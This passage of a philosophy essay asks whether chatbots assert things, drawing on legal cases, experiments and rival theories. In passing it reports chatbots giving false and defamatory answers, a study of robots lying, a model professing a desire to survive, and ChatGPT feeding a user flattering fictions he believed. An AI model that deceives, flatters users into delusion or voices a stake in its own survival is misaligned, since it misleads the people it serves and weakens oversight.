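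The modest reading offers chatbots little help. As Cousens points out in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, philosophers who require uptake usually describe it as recognition of the speaker's *intention*. If a program has no intentions, the audience has none to recognise, and people who think they have recognised one are mistaken. Replacing the intention view with the uptake view therefore doesn't avoid the question of what goes on inside the program.

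Cousens gives the example of an emailed job offer. Readers can no longer be confident that a person wrote such a message. They could treat only messages from known humans as real offers, which would preserve the theory that an offer needs an intention behind it but make it hard to hire anyone by email. Cousens would rather give up that theory and let readers respond to these messages as they always have. On his account, a message's force comes from what it contributes to the "conversational score", David Lewis's term for the running record of what the parties to a conversation have established and may do next. The email counts as an offer because it changes the score so that the reader may accept the job.

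This works well for job offers, since a firm that sends one by mistake may have to honour it. It works less well for claims, because something has to determine the score. If the score is whatever the participants think it is, it again depends entirely on the audience's response. If rules determine it, someone still has to show that they cover a chatbot's sentences.

### The ouija board and the oracle

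Suppose some friends rest their fingers on the pointer of a ouija board and ask when the last train leaves. Without noticing, they push the pointer to 2, 3, 1 and 0. They believe that a spirit has told them the time, and they act on it. Their response meets everything the ambitious reading requires, yet nobody claimed anything, because there was no spirit and none of the friends was trying to say when the train leaves.

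An oracle is a harder case because it has an institution behind it. According to Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia, and it answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked Persia and destroyed his own empire. When he sent messengers to reproach the god Apollo, the reply was that he should have asked which empire was meant. So the Greeks had a practice in which people put questions to Apollo, relied on the answers, challenged them and received a defence. Even so, if Apollo doesn't exist, he claimed nothing, though the priestess and the priests who ran the shrine may have.

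Treating a thing as something can make it so, as a banknote is money only because people accept it, but acceptance could make a ouija board's output binding without making it a claim. If a town decided that whatever the board spelled out would be tomorrow's price of bread, the bakers would be bound by it. The board would only be a device for setting prices, like the machine that draws lottery numbers, and nobody would have made a claim about bread.

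These examples show that uptake alone isn't enough, but they don't settle the case of the chatbot, because they involve no speaker. The friends are wrong to think that a spirit is answering, whereas the passenger is right that the chatbot produced the answer and would respond to a further question. Her response can't establish whether the chatbot has what a speaker needs, because that depends on the chatbot itself.

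Uptake, the hearer's recognition that a claim is being made, doesn't seem to be necessary for a claim either. For example, a ticket clerk who has been joking with his colleagues tells a passenger in earnest that the last train leaves at 22:40, but she takes it as a joke, laughs and goes to dinner. If she complains later that nobody told her, he can fairly reply that he did, and a bystander who understood him could have repeated the time on his authority. Another clerk, whose voice rises at the end of his sentences, also makes a true claim when he says "The last train leaves at 22:40", even though the passenger hears a question and answers that she has no idea.

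Perhaps neither clerk has *told* the passenger anything, if telling requires the hearer to take in what is said. But a speaker can make a claim that the hearer doesn't take in. The philosopher Rae Langton argued that when a man fails to recognise a woman's "no" as a refusal, she may have been prevented from refusing at all. Critics replied that she did refuse, and that he is at fault for not recognising it. The critics' view seems to fit claims better. Otherwise a jury that despised a witness could make it true that she had asserted nothing, and nobody could accuse the jury of ignoring what she claimed.

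### Treating outputs as testimony

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people already treat AI outputs as testimony and have thereby taken on commitments. The argument uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker. A thermometer is a mere source of information, which people check for accuracy but not for honesty. An informant is someone whose word people accept, question or reject. The argument has these steps:

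1. In most domains, people treat AI outputs as testimony. They judge them true or false, argue with them, accept corrections from them, act on them, and get annoyed when they are evasive.
2. This commits people to treating the systems as informants, whose statements they should assess on their merits.
3. People withdraw this treatment from outputs about the system's own inner states, such as "I find this problem interesting".
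4. What triggers the withdrawal is the subject, and not anything about the particular output that bears on whether it is true.
5. So the withdrawal looks more like a convenient exemption than like caution.

Petruzella allows that some users treat every output as data to verify, and asks only for fair evaluation of what chatbots say about themselves, not for belief. The argument concerns how people treat the outputs and does not settle what they are.

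Petruzella considers the objection that people only behave *as if* a chatbot were testifying, and answers that either the practice is genuine, in which case the commitments follow, or it is an elaborate pretence, in which case it is hard to see why people keep it up. A third possibility is that people are simply operating a device by talking to it. A driver who says "No, the other Leeds" to a navigation system is doing this, without treating its output as testimony or pretending to. Many exchanges with chatbots are richer, but some of the behaviour on Petruzella's list, such as pushing back and accepting a correction, would look much the same if people were only operating a device.

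Even a genuine commitment binds only the people who made it. Friends at a ouija board, for example, may question its answers and act on them. Consistency may require them to take its answers about the spirit's sorrows as seriously as its answers about trains, but being consistent doesn't make the spirit real.

Step 4 is also doubtful. Petruzella argues that if training on human talk about feelings discredits a chatbot's reports of its feelings, then training on history books should equally discredit what it says about the Battle of Hastings. The cases differ because history books are evidence about the battle, while people's descriptions of their feelings are evidence about people, not chatbots. Petruzella treats an objection of this kind as the strongest one, and replies that human reports of pain don't rest on outside evidence either. That is true, but we assume that people have some access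 to their own pain, and whether a chatbot has anything similar is the point in dispute. Petruzella is more persuasive in demanding that sceptics say what would change their minds. Consistent self-reports that matched a model's internal activity might be a start.

### What people say about a lying robot

Petruzella's evidence about how people treat chatbots comes mostly from product design and readers' sense of their own habits. Kneer (2021) tested people's judgements directly in *Can a Robot Lie?*. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept 333 after excluding those who failed an attention check, among others. Each read one version of a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. In some versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in others "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks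 she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. His statement is false in half of the versions and true in the other half, because she has gone out without his knowing.

When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human. In every version, about three quarters or more thought that Ken had intended to deceive the guest. The only clear difference was that, when the statement was accidentally true, participants were more likely to think the human had intended to deceive than the robot had.

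People who say that a robot lied presumably think it claimed something, since a lie is ordinarily a kind of claim. But the story describes what Ken "knows" and "thinks", so participants only had to decide whether a robot with beliefs could lie, not whether a robot could have beliefs. In other research that Kneer cites, most people declined the option of saying that an artificial agent had "knowledge" only in scare quotes, which suggests that they don't mean such words metaphorically. Still, Kneer's study shows little about a chatbot whose beliefs nobody has described, and nothing about honest mistakes like the 23:10.

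Andres Rosero and colleagues gave almost 500 people stories about robots that deceive, and asked them to rate and justify the deception. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports that participants tended to blame the deceptions they found unacceptable on the robot's developers or owners, especially when the robot concealed something about itself, such as the fact that it was filming. So people may call a robot a liar and still hold someone else responsible. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), Rosero says that written stories provide only a baseline, and that experiments in which people interact with a real or simulated robot would probably reveal more.

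### An airline and its website

In chatbot cases, courts ask whether someone is liable, and rarely whether the chatbot can assert anything. These are different questions even when liability depends on what a statement was or whose it was.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the case closest to the missed train. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,630 and applied in time. Air Canada refused the application, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

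The Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. Customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

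The decision therefore doesn't support the idea that the chatbot was the speaker, and it doesn't quite establish that Air Canada *asserted* anything either. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading representation, was negligent in making it, and caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. If Air Canada had taken reasonable care over its chatbot, it would have owed nothing for the same sentence. Someone can also plainly make a claim without being liable for it. A clerk who lies to a passenger about her train has made a claim, but if the passenger checks the departure board and catches the train, she has no loss to recover.

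### Whether a reader could take it as fact

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output included a false accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025 (*Walters v. OpenAI*). Under Georgia law, he had to show that a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing "actual facts" about him (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way.

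The court relied heavily on Riehl's circumstances, so this shouldn't be read as a general ruling that ChatGPT's output is not a claim. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He had seen general warnings and, according to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also produced specific warnings that it couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information about the period in question. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was invented. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the court also rejected the case because Walters hadn't shown negligence and had conceded that he suffered no actual damage, so the decision is a poor guide to closer cases.

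The court added that the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. Whether he believed it is relevant to whether someone's reputation suffered, but it doesn't determine whether the output was a claim. People make claims that nobody believes, as Pete Rose did when he denied gambling.

The Delaware Superior Court's ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* shows how much a court's answer depends on local law, even though whether someone has made a claim can't vary from state to state. The activist Robert Starbuck sued over 22 outputs of Google's AI products, many of which accused him of crimes. Google didn't contend that the outputs were true, and it assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. In July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, explaining that a plaintiff in Delaware needn't show that anyone believed the statement.

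Starbuck also relied on the AI's own statements that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he wanted the court to disbelieve the AI about his past but believe it about itself. The court replied that at this early stage it had to draw inferences in his favour, so it couldn't assume that the AI never produced the truth. The court thus allowed a machine's report about itself to count, which reverses the habit that Petruzella criticises. That doesn't make the report testimony, because a server log could have provided the same evidence. The court also looked for malice in people, so Starbuck will ultimately have to prove that the individuals at Google responsible for the outputs knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

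### Whose words they are

German courts have come closer to the philosophical question, because German law distinguishes a company's own statements from other people's statements that it helps users find. In May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Two of these had wrongly connected two publishers with subscription scams. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements and issued an injunction. Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

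The court gave several reasons. The summaries opened by answering "Yes", used their own wording and structure, and ended with advice. They also connected the publishers with certain firms, though none of the linked pages did so. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court interpreted the summaries as a sensible and unbiased audience would understand them, regardless of what anyone intended. But it denied that any mind lay behind the opinions in them. In the translation that Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes, an AI's opinion is "not the expression of an acquired conviction". Google has announced an appeal.

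Most of these reasons show that the linked websites didn't make the statements. They support attributing the statements to Google mainly if *somebody* must have made them. The court had a practical reason to assume that somebody did, because the publishers could not have sued the websites for something the websites never said, and might have had no remedy if they couldn't sue Google either. A court may properly act against the party best able to prevent a harm, so a philosopher can accept the injunction and still think that nobody made the claim.

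Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result about the same product. A perfume maker complained that AI Overviews used its brand names when describing cheaper imitations. It argued before LG Berlin II (2026) that users would take the summaries as Google's own because Google hadn't marked them as anyone else's. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court disagreed and held that a reasonably observant user sees the summaries as a way of presenting search results, not as advertising by Google. The case concerned trademarks, and SKW Schwarz thinks the two decisions are compatible.

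The Berlin and Munich cases probably are different, but not because users respond differently. The Berlin summaries mostly matched the pages they linked to, while the Munich ones included invented material. A user who doesn't open the links can't tell the two kinds apart. So if whose statement a summary is depends partly on whether it repeats its sources or invents material, users' responses alone can't settle the question. Relying on that distinction also has the odd result that a summary becomes more fully Google's own the further it departs from its sources.

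The author is easier to name when an AI system posts from its own account. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that in September 2025 a Hamburg court prohibited xAI from spreading a false statement about the campaign group Campact through the "@grok" account on X. The statement, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, was that taxpayers fund the group. The court addressed its order to the company, which, unlike Grok, can pay a fine.

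### Honesty rules for models

Developers also write norms for what their models say. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Its honesty rules apply to "sincere assertions" and are stricter than the rules most people live by, since they exclude even white lies. They don't cover brainstorming, persuasive essays or a role the user has asked the model to play. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In its 2025 versions, the assistant should not mislead users through deliberate falsehoods or by withholding something important, unless a user overrides this default. The Model Spec also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

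Anthropic's rule presupposes that Claude makes sincere assertions, but it can't turn Claude's outputs into assertions. Someone who doubts that a model asserts anything will conclude that the rule either has nothing to apply to or applies to outputs that resemble assertions. A designer's rule is also only one possible reason a norm might bind a speaker, and a weak one on its own.

Such documents can still change the facts on which the other accounts of assertion rely. Training on them may give a model's outputs the function of being true, and may make the model respond differently to a sincere question and to a request for a story. If the model does respond differently, it has acquired some of the sensitivity that a speaker bound by a norm needs. Experiments are needed to find out how well this training works. Publishing the rules also gives users a reason to expect honest answers, but Anthropic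 commits itself only to an aim for its models' behaviour, not to the truth of what a model says about a particular train.

The Model Spec allows the rule to be overridden, but if a norm defines assertion, nobody can switch it off and leave the act unchanged. Suppose a user asks the assistant to invent reassuring departure times for a game. The user knows the answers are part of the game, so the assistant makes no claim for the rule to govern. If a railway company secretly gave the same instruction, the answers would still be claims, because passengers wouldn't know about the instruction. In these cases, a claim is cancelled by an understanding that both parties share, which a rule in the developer's document can describe but can't replace.

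### What a warning can cancel

When Riehl used ChatGPT in May 2023, a notice below the text box warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". This wording comes from a court filing by OpenAI, which also cited terms of use describing ChatGPT as a tool for producing draft language that users must verify. Walters replied that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who begins "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and then spreads the story. He argued in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* that libel law would be very different if a few disclaimers were enough.

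Whether a disclaimer cancels a claim depends on what the disclaimer is about. "The following is a story" marks the text after it as fiction, so an invented departure time in the story isn't a claim. "This information may contain errors" doesn't stop the statements it covers from being claims. The author of a reference book may write in the preface that some mistakes surely remain, yet still assert each entry. Readers rely on the entries a little less but still treat them as claims. "We accept no liability for errors" concerns who will pay for mistakes, and it would make little sense if the text weren't supposed to be true.

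A general warning under every answer also doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. A passenger who is told "I have no timetable for Sundays, but on weekdays it's 23:10" knows what to check, and has been given a narrower claim than a flat statement about tonight. The specific warnings that Riehl received about the link and the missing period therefore justify the decision in *Walters* better than the notice below the text box does.

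A company can't easily promote a chatbot as useful while telling people not to rely on it. If passengers followed the warning "do not rely on these answers", they would have no reason to ask the railway's chatbot about trains. When Google argued that sensible users know they have to check an AI Overview, the Munich court replied that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if everyone regarded them as unreliable. It compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, whose publisher is still liable for a headline that can be understood by itself. The Delaware court has not yet decided what effect Google's warnings have, because it doesn't yet know what the warnings contained or which users saw them.

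The chatbot's answer of 23:10 did not become its claim just because the passenger took it as one. A tribunal that followed *Moffatt* would probably hold the railway company responsible for the answer if the company had been careless. If the answer was otherwise a claim, small print saying that answers may contain errors would not have changed that.

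## Partial assertion and make-believe

If taking a sentence as a claim doesn't make it one, then either chatbots make claims or users are mistaken in thinking they do. Several philosophers have looked for a position between these two. Users may only be pretending that a chatbot is telling them things, or the chatbot may be doing something like asserting, or asserting to some degree or in some sense of the word.

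### Playing along with the machine

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, mostly by repeating what users typed and asking how it made them feel. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with DOCTOR, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people.

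Mallory thinks this is unfair to the secretary. If she had believed DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she would have believed she was among the first humans to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely she was playing along, like someone who cries at the theatre, and didn't want a colleague to watch.

Mallory takes his account of this kind of play from the philosopher Kendall Walton. A prop is a real object that helps to settle what players should imagine, such as a carpet in a game where the floor is lava. Players usually care about what they imagine. But someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants to tell people where a real town is, and the boot is a convenient way to do so. Walton calls this prop-oriented make-believe, and Mallory thinks people often use chatbots in the same way. On his view, the words on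 the screen are props and the speaker is a fictional character. The passenger pretends that this character has answered her because she wants to find out about a real train.

A user needn't be aware of pretending. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) accept Mallory's account for the sake of argument and compare the make-believe it describes to giving directions by the stars. A friend can tell you to find Orion's belt and look up from there without either of you thinking about the Greek hunter, but if anyone asked, you would both agree that there is no hunter in the sky.

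On this account, the passenger only makes believe that someone told her the time, but she really believes that the train leaves then. Mallory explains how such a belief can be knowledge by comparing chatbots to instruments. A pocket calculator doesn't mean anything by "2", but its outputs reliably match the results people would get by hand, so treating it as if it answered questions is a good way to learn sums. People can treat a ouija board the same way, but they won't learn anything from it. What the passenger could learn from the chatbot depends on where it gets its times, not on whether anyone has spoken.

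Mallory also holds that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless. Fictionalism about *claims* doesn't require this view, which is false if Green is right that a program's words keep their usual meaning. In that case, the passenger would only have to make believe that someone was using the sentence to make a claim.

### Cardboard trains and real ones

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats chatbots like calculators, in that neither speaks and a chatbot is merely a more effective prop. Mallory expected this objection and answers that characters in computer games have become far more convincing since Pac-Man without becoming any more real. But Williams and Bayne think that chatbots have come closer to being speakers, not just to seeming like them, because they probably have internal states that resemble beliefs.

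Mallory could give a better answer by granting that a chatbot is much closer than a calculator to being a speaker, while maintaining that conversation with it is still make-believe. Children can pretend to drive to Leeds in a cardboard box or in a retired locomotive at a museum. The locomotive has nearly all the parts of a working one, and a mechanic might even get it running, but as long as it stands still, the journey is make-believe in both. A fictionalist who argues this way must also explain what would make the pretence unnecessary. Mallory, writing in 2023, applied his theory only to the chatbots of the time and allowed that later ones might have intentions and follow conventions, so whether it applies has to be reassessed for each new generation.

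Some users plainly aren't pretending. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines conversations between a man named Brooks and ChatGPT, which played a helper called Lawrence and cast Brooks as a lone inventor and a whistleblower. The plots were familiar from science fiction, but Brooks believed what Lawrence told him. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded and argues only that most aren't. Still, the case shows that a conversation can be full of fiction without the user treating it as fiction. Researchers would have to look at what else users think and do to find out whether those users are making believe.

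### Reports and apologies

The model may also be playing a part. According to *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a model that answers factual questions can be described as playing a helpful assistant, but in this narrow setting playing one differs little from being one. An actor hired to play an information clerk at a real station would have to give real train times to passengers who were not watching a play. By contrast, a model that professes a desire to survive is merely role-playing.

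Magnus and colleagues make a similar distinction from the user's perspective. Pretending that a chatbot has reported something can lead a user to facts about the world, whereas pretending that it has apologised leads only to further pretence about the chatbot. In one of their examples, a user tells Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer has cost them $130. Copilot replies that it is really sorry and wants to help make things right, but pretending that this is an apology doesn't help the user get the money back.

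Fictionalism therefore predicts that if people make believe in order to get information, they will rely on a chatbot's train times but give little weight to its expressions of regret. Petruzella calls it inconsistent to trust chatbots about the world but not about themselves, whereas a fictionalist would expect this. Magnus and colleagues cite research in which users preferred apologies that gave explanations and expressed sympathy. This does not necessarily count against the prediction, because people can like a sympathetic reply without thinking that anyone is sorry. A better test would be whether a chatbot's apology makes users less likely to ask the company for a refund.

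### Announcements at the station

At a station, an automated voice says that the 22:40 to Leeds will leave from platform 2. Nickel and the philosopher Billy Wheeler hold that a machine can assert something only if it could be insincere, which rules out simple announcements like this one. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, find that odd, because the same words over the same loudspeaker would be an assertion if an employee said them. They propose a category of "quasi-testimony". A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if:

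1. people designed and built the machine to produce this output in a way that is, for the hearer, sufficiently like testimony;
2. the output conforms to an epistemic norm that is parasitic on, or sufficiently similar to, the norm for testimony in that context.

The announcement seems to meet both conditions. It uses the words an employee would use, and passengers expect it to be right for much the same reasons they would expect an employee to be right. A date printed on a photograph counts too, but a heart trace doesn't, because it isn't in language.

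But suppose the train is at platform 1. If the norm requires truth, the announcement doesn't conform to it and so isn't quasi-testimony. On this reading no machine could give false quasi-testimony, and the chatbot's answer of 23:10 wouldn't qualify either. Freiman and Miller can't intend this, since they say that the date on a photograph can be false. They need the output to be *subject* to the norm, whether or not it conforms. Their discussion of instruments suggests that a loudspeaker is subject to a norm because the people who design, calibrate and maintain it follow norms in doing so. This is plausible for loudspeakers, but it means that the norm applies to the engineers rather than to the machine.

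Green and Michel ask why anyone needs the word "quasi" if the announcement really is an assertion. Freiman and Miller use it because they see four differences between machines and people: machines can't make playful assertions, can't easily leave the context they were programmed for, have no moral worth and make different kinds of mistakes, such as charging a man's card $81 billion for a tank of petrol. The first two differences no longer hold, since chatbots joke and change the subject with ease. Freiman and Miller said that they would have to rethink the notion of quasi-assertion if this happened. It still suits the loudspeaker, but, as Williams and Bayne complain, it misses what is distinctive about chatbots.

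### The toddler who says "zoo!"

Williams and Bayne start with a toddler who is asked what she did today and says "zoo!" An older sibling who gave the same answer would be claiming to have been to the zoo, but it is unclear whether the toddler is, because she may not fully understand the word or have any idea what her hearer believes. Williams and Bayne compare her to a child who can take a few hesitant steps, and who is somewhere between being unable to walk and walking. They place the toddler between not asserting and asserting, and call what she does proto-assertion.

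A speaker can also meet the main requirements that philosophers place on assertion only in part. Williams and Bayne argue that objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots meet these requirements partially rather than fully.

A speaker can understand a word only partly. A toddler who says "dino!" at the right pictures may have a confused idea of what a dinosaur is, and a blind person can partly grasp "red" by knowing what follows from calling something red. Chatbots could partly understand many words in the same way, and those that process images and sound are not limited to text.

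*Attitudes.* Williams and Bayne cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Other researchers found internal states that represent a task, such as translating a text into Spanish, and were able to alter them to start or interrupt the task. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states function in some ways like beliefs and intentions.

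Full assertion may require thoughts about the hearer's thoughts, which children under three arguably don't have. Proto-assertion may require only some sensitivity to what the hearer knows and needs to know.

*Relation to norms.* Experiments suggest that young children have a rudimentary grasp of the norms for assertion, and they learn from parents' corrections, such as "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros." Chatbots mostly behave as the norms require, and some respond to correction. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are much closer than toddlers to full speakers in this respect.

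The self-recalibrating thermometer from *AI assertion* poses a problem for this account. It meets two of the three conditions for being open to sanction, so it seems to be a proto-asserter, which would make the notion trivial. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks nearly all the other features. It does, but they say that a proto-asserter may have only *some* of the features of assertion, and the thermometer has some. They need a minimum that every proto-asserter must meet. Understanding is the natural candidate, because a system that doesn't understand its outputs at all isn't putting anything forward as true. Requiring understanding would exclude the thermometer and the parrot that squawks "It's raining".

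The comparison with walking is less helpful for chatbots. Parents treat "zoo!" as a claim partly because their daughter will soon be making full ones, whereas the railway may replace its chatbot before it develops any further. Williams and Bayne say that chatbots aren't exactly like toddlers. The toddler example shows that there is a middle ground between asserting and not asserting, but placing the chatbot there requires evidence about its own abilities.

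### Whether anyone can half assert something

Green and Michel doubt that a system can partly assert something. Nickel had written that language-generating systems meet the criteria for being "speech actants", roughly speakers, "to a substantial degree". Green and Michel reply that this doesn't settle whether the systems perform speech acts, because it isn't clear what it would mean to perform one in part. They regard asserting as a qualitative notion, like betting or promising.

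This seems right about a bet at a racecourse, where the bookmaker either has to pay or doesn't. But even legal acts can have only some of their usual effects. Under English law, a sixteen-year-old who orders an electric guitar can generally hold the shop to the contract, but the shop can't hold the teenager to it. An assertion could likewise have only some of its usual effects.

Green and Michel also have to explain how children begin to assert. If nothing lies between asserting and not asserting, there must be a particular day on which a child makes her first assertion. They could say the boundary is vague, as it is for "adult" in ordinary speech, so some utterances are neither clearly assertions nor clearly something else. But that would concede much of what Williams and Bayne want.

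A partial *ability* is easier to accept than a partial act. Someone who can swim only ten metres really swims them. Similarly, a chatbot with a limited ability to assert might make full assertions about trains and none about its feelings. Williams and Bayne use "proto-assertion" for both the ability and the act, which makes this possibility easy to miss.

### Whether a norm can be partly in force

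If a norm defines assertion, partial assertion seems to require a norm that is partly in force, whereas a norm such as a speed limit either applies to a driver or doesn't. But it can be unclear whether a norm binds someone, since communities hold some speakers to it more firmly than others, and speakers differ in how well they can respond to it. A norm can also consist of several duties, only some of which apply to a given speaker. Parents correct a toddler who mistakes a rhinoceros for a dinosaur, but they don't accuse her of carelessness with the evidence. Passengers expect a chatbot to give the right time and to correct a wrong one, but few expect it to make amends.

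The bundle fits the commitment view well, because a speaker can have some liabilities without others. It doesn't fit Williamson's account, which defines assertion by a single rule. On his account, a chatbot could be a borderline case of a speaker bound by the rule, but it couldn't be bound by only part of it.

In the preprint *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) denies that the most important difference is one of degree. Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitive systems, which adjust their outputs to fit a norm, from norm-responsible agents, which recognise that the norm applies to them and treat their claims as their own commitments. Leighton thinks language models are only norm-sensitive. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia apologises and says Canberra when a user corrects it, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. It may also reason to opposite conclusions in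 two conversations without any pressure to reconcile them. Leighton thinks lasting memory doesn't fix this, because retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as taking responsibility for it.

The example of toddlers doesn't refute Leighton, since a child could gradually acquire something that differs in kind from what she had before. But Leighton calls the gap a conceptual distinction that better training will not overcome, yet also limits the analysis to current architectures and training methods. If the analysis is limited in that way, the gap could close, and researchers could look for signs of this. They could give the railway's chatbot a record of what it had told each passenger and see whether it explained changed answers to returning passengers, or tried to reach those it had misled, without being instructed to. A chatbot that reliably did both would be treating its earlier answers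 as commitments in most of the ways that matter to a passenger.

### Several senses or several purposes

In 2024 Marsili defined assertion by a single set of conditions. In a later talk, *Rethinking Illocutionary Force in the Age of AI*, Marsili (2025) proposed instead to extend several theories of force to machines, arguing that machine utterances satisfy them to different degrees. Marsili takes the same approach to assertion in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*. The chatbot's answer of 23:10 might fit well with a theory on which asserting something means presenting it as true, less well with one that requires the speaker to be committed to it, and badly with Grice's. This would explain why people feel that chatbots assert in some sense but not in another.

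Pluralism can seem too easy, because any two people who disagree could be using a word in different senses. It would be more informative if it predicted when people will disagree. For example, it might predict that people will all say the chatbot "gave" the wrong time, disagree about whether it "told" the passenger anything, and mostly deny that it "vouched for" the time. A philosopher who thinks assertion is one thing should instead expect answers to converge as people learn more about how the chatbot works.

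Leighton's answer sounds similar, but it gives a larger role to people's purposes. Leighton thinks that rival theories share a core: responding to what others say, clearing up misunderstandings and correcting mistakes. For example, if a user asks about Paris and then explains that they meant Paris, Texas, a chatbot starts again with the right town. Each theory adds further requirements, such as Grice's intentions, which Leighton would include only when they help with the question at hand. The core may be all we need to explain how a passenger uses a chatbot to plan her evening, but we also need norm-responsibility to decide who must answer for a mistake. For Marsili, by contrast, a chatbot satisfies a given theory to some degree whatever anyone wants to know.

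A follower of Grice will not accept that intentions are optional. A Gricean can say that a person and a program that coordinate their words aren't yet talking to each other, just as two strangers who happen to walk in step aren't going for a walk together. Leighton's core is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it rests on the assumption that coordination is what matters most about language.

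### What each view would notice

Suppose the railway company secretly replaces its chatbot with an enormous file of stored replies, one for every possible conversation, and passengers can't tell the difference. For Mallory, nothing important has changed, because the props are the same. For Freiman and Miller, the replies are still quasi-testimony if someone keeps them accurate. For Williams and Bayne, the replies have lost most of what made them proto-assertions, since the file has no belief-like states and understands nothing. Leighton's shared core remains, while Marsili can say that the replies now fit theories that require a mind less well, and fit the others as well as before. Green and Michel require objectives, so if the chatbot had any, it could have performed speech acts that the file can't.

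Suppose instead that the company keeps the chatbot but lets it answer only by moving the hands of a dial. Its output is no longer quasi-testimony, because it isn't in language, but any belief-like states behind it are unchanged. These philosophers therefore disagree about whether a reply's status depends on what passengers do with it, how it is presented or what produces it, and not just about what to call it.

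Some of the dispute is about the word "assertion", though. Philosophers could agree that the chatbot partly understands timetables, has something like beliefs about trains, corrects itself when challenged and has nothing to lose, and still disagree about what to call its reply. Williams and Bayne would call it a proto-assertion, and a stricter philosopher would say it wasn't an assertion, but they would expect the chatbot and the passenger to behave in the same way. The choice of word matters only if something depends on it. When a rule uses the word "assertion", as Anthropic's honesty rules do, it makes sense to ask what the rule is for.

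On Mallory's view, nobody claimed that the last train leaves at 23:10, and the passenger used the sentence as if someone had. On Williams and Bayne's view, the chatbot did something short of claiming it. Their view describes a capable chatbot better, but it still doesn't explain whom the passenger can hold responsible for the answer.
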